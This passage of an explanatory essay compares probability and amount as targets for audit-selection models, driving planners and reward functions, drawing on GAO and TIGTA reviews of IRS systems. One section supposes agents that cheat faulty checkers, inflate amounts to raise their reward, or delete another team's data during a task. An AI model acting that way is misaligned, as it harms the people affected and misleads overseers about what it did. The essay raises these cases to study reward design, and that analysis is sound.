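The selfish planner also multiplied probability by harm, so this result comes from counting more people's injuries, not from switching to a magnitude target. The harm estimate is partly a yes-or-no measure, because it is the probability of an injury rated at least "serious" on a standard medical scale, so a survivable serious injury counts the same as a death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they didn't want the software to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out age, gender and damage to property.

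In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the 2022 planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planned path may be exact, but the other driver doesn't know that path. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculate it separately from each side's point of view, including how predictable the car is to others.

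In 683 simulated scenes, a car that balanced its own risk against the risk to others faced 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than one that accounted only for its own, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that accounted only for the risk to others did worst overall because its own risk was so high. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, and the researchers chose by hand how uncertain those road users were about its movements, so the gains on a real road could be quite different.

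### Why larger rewards for larger stakes can go wrong

The first difficulty with training on the value of each task, instead of on pass or fail, is that a few large rewards can dominate training, as a few large tax errors can when a model predicts amounts. If an agent attempts 999 tasks worth $10 each and one worth $10,000, with a 50% chance of success on every task, the large task accounts for half of the money but 99.9% of the variance in the total reward. Yu and colleagues capped their rewards partly for this reason, and their uncapped version won a smaller share of the points.

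Giving a quality more weight in the reward can make that quality worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to draw diagrams of business processes. When correct syntax had 60% of the weight in the reward, a Llama model's syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. A Qwen model responded better to the weights, so the effect depends on the model as well as the reward.

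Rewarding an agent by amount also gives it more to gain from cheating. If a faulty checker sometimes accepts bad work, the agent earns 1,000 times as much for getting bad work past it on a $10,000 task as on a $10 task, so training encourages cheating most where it does the most damage. An agent that can influence the amount can cheat more easily by inflating it. For example, if a company rewards an agent for the value of the fraud it stops and counts every blocked payment as fraud, the agent earns more by blocking a large honest payment than by catching a small theft.

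A reward can include only the harms that somebody has priced. Suppose an agent earns $500 for moving a client's files but deletes another team's data in the process, which costs that team $20,000 to restore. The agent's reward is $500 if the developer counts dollars and 1 if the developer counts successes, and neither includes the other team's loss. The developer could subtract that loss, but would have to anticipate the accident and estimate its cost. If nobody can make a reasonable estimate, a strict limit on the chance of deleting anyone else's data may protect that team better than an invented dollar figure, even though the limit treats a lost draft and a lost archive the same.

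## Whether reviews of the specification catch the choice

A *specification review* examines what a system is meant to predict or maximise, while an accuracy test checks how well it does so. The choice between likelihood and amount ought to come up in a specification review. In practice, many reviewers rely on performance figures, which analysts usually calculate from the same labels the model learned from.

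### Why a model passes its own test

With a fixed number of checks and correct estimates, ranking by probability gives the lowest expected share of wrong flags. An official who compares models by that share will therefore favour a probability target before seeing any data, and one who compares them by money recovered will likewise favour a magnitude target. In the tax simulations, each random forest did better on the measure that matched its training, so an agency cannot use either result to decide which target to use.

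Other common checks have the same weakness. A model passes a calibration test if about 10% of the returns it scores near 10% contain an error, whether those errors are $100 or $100,000. Comparing false positive rates between groups can show that one group gets more wrong flags, but not whether a different target would have shifted those flags to other people.

To protect innocent people, some agencies may refuse to adopt a new model if it raises the share of wrong flags. Switching from predicting probability to predicting amount normally raises that share, so the rule would block the switch almost every time, no matter how much more money the new model found.

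### How the IRS judged its audit selection

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how the IRS chooses returns to audit among those that claim refundable credits, most of them EITC claims. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that an automated system called the Dependent Database picked 264,577 of the responsible division's 326,850 audits in fiscal year 2022.

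The system first applied rules that flagged a return if, for example, the same taxpayer number appeared twice or a government database contradicted what the taxpayer said about a child. A scoring model then predicted whether an audit would end in "change" or "no change". The IRS ranked the flagged returns by the model's score and audited from the top until it had filled its planned workload. The model's target was a probability, and the IRS judged the system mainly by its no-change rate.

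The IRS did consider dollars at an earlier stage, when staff used a planning tool to decide how many audits of each type to carry out. They could optimise the plan for revenue, the no-change rate, the length of an audit or the share of taxpayers who reply, and in recent years they had chosen revenue. They then used likelihood, not dollars, to decide which people to audit. A reviewer who read only the planning documents could easily conclude that the agency was going after the largest amounts.

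After an earlier GAO recommendation, the IRS defined fair enforcement partly as a process that selects returns "based on the likelihood of reporting errors". A reviewer who checked the system against that definition would not question its probability target, but would see the target as evidence that the system was fair.

### Unanswered letters

When a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS disallows the claim and the audit counts as a "change", which also distorts the no-change rate. GAO groups these audits with those in which the taxpayer sent too little evidence, and calls both default audits. In each fiscal year from 2017 to 2022, 25% to 36% of the Dependent Database audits ended because the taxpayer never replied.

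Suppose an office audits 100 returns of each of two kinds. In kind A, 40 returns contain an error and everyone replies, so the no-change rate is 60%. In kind B, 30 returns contain an error, but half of the people don't reply, whether or not they made a mistake. The office changes the returns of all 50 people who didn't reply and of the 15 who replied but had made a mistake, so the no-change rate is 35%. If the office tries to lower its no-change rate, it will move its audits to kind B, where errors are rarer. Of the 70 people there whose returns were correct, 35 will lose money because they didn't answer a letter.

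IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Officials accepted that some people who don't reply are probably eligible, but told GAO that earlier research hadn't suggested there were many. They also estimated that the method overstates noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. If they are right, unanswered letters make the no-change rate look too low but probably explain little of the racial gap.

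IRS managers, programmers and other staff met every year to discuss the selection criteria and the previous year's no-change rate, and they kept detailed notes. But GAO found no systematic check of all the system's data and assumptions. Some risk scores varied by sex, and nobody had updated them since 2001. The IRS's evidence that its rules were valid was equally old and didn't explain why it had chosen those rules.

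Under the scoring model, a return could also trigger every rule that another return triggered, plus others, and still get a lower score. This would happen, for example, if the score were the average confidence of the triggered rules. A return that triggered one rule with 90% confidence would score 90%, and triggering a second rule with 50% confidence would lower its score to 70%. An overall no-change rate wouldn't reveal this fault.

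### What the reviewers recommended

GAO came close to identifying the choice of target. The IRS had been developing a new scoring model since 2020 and measured revenue in the pilot. GAO says revenue reflects the extent of noncompliance "rather than just its presence", and it recommended that the IRS use additional measures, such as revenue, to judge its selection system. But GAO didn't recommend training a model on amounts or finding out who would be audited under each target. Measuring revenue shows how much a list brought in, but an office needs a second list to see how much the first one missed. The IRS agreed with the recommendation and replied that it already looked at both measures.

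The new scoring model had a lower no-change rate than the old one and selected largely different returns. A high share of the audits it selected were default audits, so its no-change rate may be lower partly because it picked people who don't answer letters. The IRS put the model into use in 2024 and said it expected the model to reduce racial disparity.

GAO also asked the IRS to calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all audits, excluding all default audits, and excluding only audits that ended because nobody replied. In the example with two kinds of return, excluding the audits where nobody replied raises the rate for kind B from 35% to 70% and leaves kind A at 60%, so the office would then prefer kind A.

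The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, published two reports in May 2025. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* describes two pilots of new models for choosing which EITC returns to audit. One model would be tested against the Dependent Database at finding errors of all kinds. The other selects returns for postal audits of business expenses, to explore Elzayn and colleagues' finding that pursuing larger amounts of underreported tax could raise revenue and reduce the racial gap.

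TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing that gap. Officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, regardless of who they are. This leaves the choice of target open, because "levels" could mean the chance of an error or the amount owed.

A numerical goal would also need a defined measure of the gap, because the IRS could report a large improvement in percentage points without changing how it picks people. It started 53% fewer EITC audits in fiscal year 2024 than in 2023. Cutting the 2014 audit rates by the same proportion would lower them from 3.00% to about 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.49% for others. The gap would shrink from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still be audited at nearly three times the rate of other claimants.

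### A pilot that found more money and more innocent people

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers another new model, which selects ordinary individual returns. In a pilot, the model led to more tax per examiner hour but also a higher no-change rate. Managers had not decided whether to use it.

The IRS didn't train the model on the amounts found in past audits, although this result resembles the effect of switching to a magnitude target. The model learns from current returns how the lines of a return normally relate. A companion model built on the same data estimates what each line should be and gives a higher risk score when the reported figure is further from that estimate. If the selection model works similarly, someone with an unusual but honest year could get a high score. The pilot is therefore evidence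 that managers face this trade-off, but not that predicting amounts caused it.

The published report doesn't give the increase in revenue or in the no-change rate, so readers can't work out how much extra tax the IRS would collect for each extra innocent person audited. TIGTA also blacked out much of the model's description.

TIGTA treats the no-change rate as a key measure and criticises the IRS for burdening people who have done nothing wrong. It also suggests adding an algorithm that factors in how much extra tax an audit might bring in. If the IRS gave that algorithm much weight, it would probably audit more innocent people. TIGTA doesn't discuss this conflict, although it recommends that the IRS draw up a plan for measuring whether its models work. The IRS had tested some of them before deployment, but it had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they did better than the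 methods they replaced.

### What has happened since

The web page for GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) lists all six of the report's recommendations as open. The latest notes on the page are from January 2025, when the IRS said it would present the three no-change rates at a review that June and finish guidance on checking for bias by September. The government's site for inspectors' reports also lists as open the recommendations from TIGTA's review of the selection models.

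The IRS expected preliminary results from the business-expenses pilot in June 2025. It planned to start the other EITC pilot in fiscal year 2025 and have results about a year later. It doesn't appear to have published results from either pilot, so people outside the agency can't yet tell whether the changes reduced the gap.

Staff cuts have made reviews harder. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the team that oversees the IRS's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits will also mean less data for training and checking models.

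In February 2026 the IRS brought back a process in which its own specialists, including lawyers and data scientists, review high-impact uses of AI. The IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all such uses. Staff must also record each model's type, data, inputs and outputs. But a record that calls the output a "risk score" could refer to either target.

TIGTA returned to the subject in September 2026. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that four of the five AI uses in TIGTA's example had no documents describing how the IRS had tested them. IRS staff said they had checked the data but hadn't prioritized writing down standard procedures. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use as of November. Cohn (2026) adds in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS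 uses AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

Better records of data quality wouldn't necessarily reveal the choice of target. A perfectly accurate file of past audits shows both whether each return had an error and how large the error was, so a team can use the file to train a model to predict either one.

GAO notes that some of the researchers behind the study of racial disparities, which used random audits to expose the effect of the target, worked at the IRS. The random audits come from the agency's National Research Program, and the IRS has been testing AI models to help choose the returns for it. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the documentation of these models was incomplete. If a model makes some returns more likely to enter the sample, researchers need to know how much more likely so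 they can correct for it. Without that record, the best data for comparing targets would become less useful.

### How teams settle on a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The data scientists wanted a target to be valid, but also simple, easy to predict, usable elsewhere and affordable. If a target didn't meet one of these criteria, they might replace it with another or combine several outcomes into one.

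Such a process can easily replace an amount with a yes or no. Amounts are often harder to predict, especially when a few very large ones dominate, so a team that tries both may keep the yes-or-no version because it appears to work better. A later reviewer would see a model that predicts its target well and might never learn that the team had wanted to predict something else. In the project that Passi and Barocas followed, testing the model against the 500 cutoff would have revealed little about whom a car dealer would finance.

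No study appears to have measured how often reviewers notice the choice between likelihood and amount. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers several system descriptions, some with a target that doesn't suit the stated purpose, and counting how many of those mismatches the reviewers question.

In Zhang and Coston's experiment, many of the language models' responses mentioned a problem with the target but didn't handle it properly in the code. Someone who read only the explanations could have approved them. The problem there was which event to predict, so the rate of such responses may be different for the choice between likelihood and amount.

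### The crashes a reward function accepts

Reviewers can learn more by working out what a formula would accept in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions and apply them to published work on training self-driving cars. One check is to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn it a higher reward.

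Suppose a car earns 1 point for each kilometre it drives, loses 100 points for a crash and earns nothing when parked. Driving earns more than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 100 km per crash. A car that covers 15,000 km a year could crash 149 times and still have a positive total. If the designers think a car should stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 km per crash, the penalty has to be 500,000 points.

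Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published reward functions. Even the strictest gave a higher reward for driving than for staying parked unless the car crashed more than about 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. The penalties therefore didn't reflect what people would tolerate on a road. The trained cars wouldn't necessarily crash that often, because a car still earns more by crashing less.

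An accuracy test would miss this, since a car can be excellent at maximising a badly chosen reward. But the check also has a gap. In the example, a scraped bumper and a fatal collision both lose the car 100 points, so one scrape counts as much as one death. The distance between crashes doesn't reveal that, so a reviewer would also need to ask how many scrapes equal one death under the reward.

### What European law asks

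The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition concerns the harm an AI system could do to people, not the quantity the system predicts, so it doesn't rule out a system that considers only probability. For example, a benefit office could assess both the likelihood and the severity of wrongly stopping someone's payments and still use a model that predicts only whether a claim is irregular.

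The Act's documentation rules bear more directly on the choice of target. The provider of a high-risk system must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, explain its main design choices, and justify its performance measures. A careful reviewer could use these answers to identify the target. But a provider could reply that the system optimises the detection of irregular claims and that its measure is the share of flags that are correct. These answers would be consistent with each other, and the rules do not clearly require the provider to train a second model on amounts or to say whom that model would flag instead.

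Many of the systems described here also fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive or keep essential benefits, but its entry for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Under the Act's introductory text, tax authorities' administrative work shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement either.

### Written principles and reward data

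AI developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, for instance, Anthropic asks the model to consider both how many people might misuse an answer and how much harm could follow. Readers learn what the company wants, but not whether its raters recorded a vote, a score or an estimate of harm.

This matters because votes can't convey that kind of instruction, as Whitfill and Slocum's proof implies. A company could rewrite its principles to treat a dangerous medical error as a thousand times worse than a spelling mistake. If its raters still only chose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and already chose correctly, the labels would stay the same.

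A reviewer would have to see the instructions to raters, a sample of their answers, the loss function and any weights or rescaling. Code that appears to include the stakes can still mislead, because a later step may cancel them out, as the division in GRPO does.

The developer can check whether the stated stakes affect training by training a small model twice on the same data, making one type of mistake count 100 times as much in the second run. If that mistake is no rarer in the second run, and the model was still making it often enough to learn from, the stated stakes probably aren't affecting the training. Outside reviewers usually can't run this experiment, so they depend on the developer to run it or give them access.

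### A test with two targets

An office can find out what its choice of target does by training a model for each and comparing the two lists of people:

1. Collect a random sample of past cases with known outcomes, including amounts, and set part of it aside for testing.
2. Train one model to predict whether the event happens and another to predict the amount, using the same cases, features and type of model.
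3. Rank the test cases by each model's score and select from the top until the office's real budget runs out, whether that is a number of cases, a sum of money or staff hours.
4. Separate the people on both lists from those on only one.
5. Count the false positives on each list by group, and divide by the number of innocent people in that group.

Suppose that a tax office has 20,000 randomly audited returns for testing and can select 1,000 of them. The sample includes 12,000 wage earners and 4,000 business owners whose returns are correct. These are invented results:

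| | Only on the probability list | Only on the amount list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Wage earners wrongly flagged | 150 | 40 | 30 |
| Business owners wrongly flagged | 30 | 260 | 30 |
| Tax found | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $2.0 million |

Switching from probability to amount raises the share of flags that are wrong from 24% to 36%. A reviewer who stopped there would find 120 more false positives, but would not see from the lists that 110 fewer wage earners and 230 more business owners would be wrongly flagged. An innocent person in either group has a 1.5% chance of being flagged under the probability target, but under the amount target the chance is about 0.6% for wage earners and 7% for business owners. With the switch, the office would find an extra $15,000 for each additional false positive.

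The office should also retrain the probability model with a different random seed. If this alone replaces 300 of the 1,000 people, much of the difference between the two lists may come from chance rather than the target.

An office without random audits can still compare the names on the two lists, although it won't know who is innocent. It could then investigate 100 people chosen at random from each set of 600 who are on only one list. In this example, about 30 of the 100 from the probability list and 50 of the 100 from the amount list would turn out to be innocent, give or take about ten percentage points. This would give a rough idea of how often each target is wrong, but breaking the results down by group would take more investigations.

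The test doesn't settle which list the office should use, and it compares only the targets that someone thought to include. In the IRS's case, the racial gap depended more on whether the target was wrongly claimed credits or all unpaid tax than on whether it was likelihood or amount, so the office should train a pair of models for each kind of loss it might pursue. The office also has to record what happened to the people it wrongly flagged, because a count of 260 business owners doesn't show how much harm each of them suffered.
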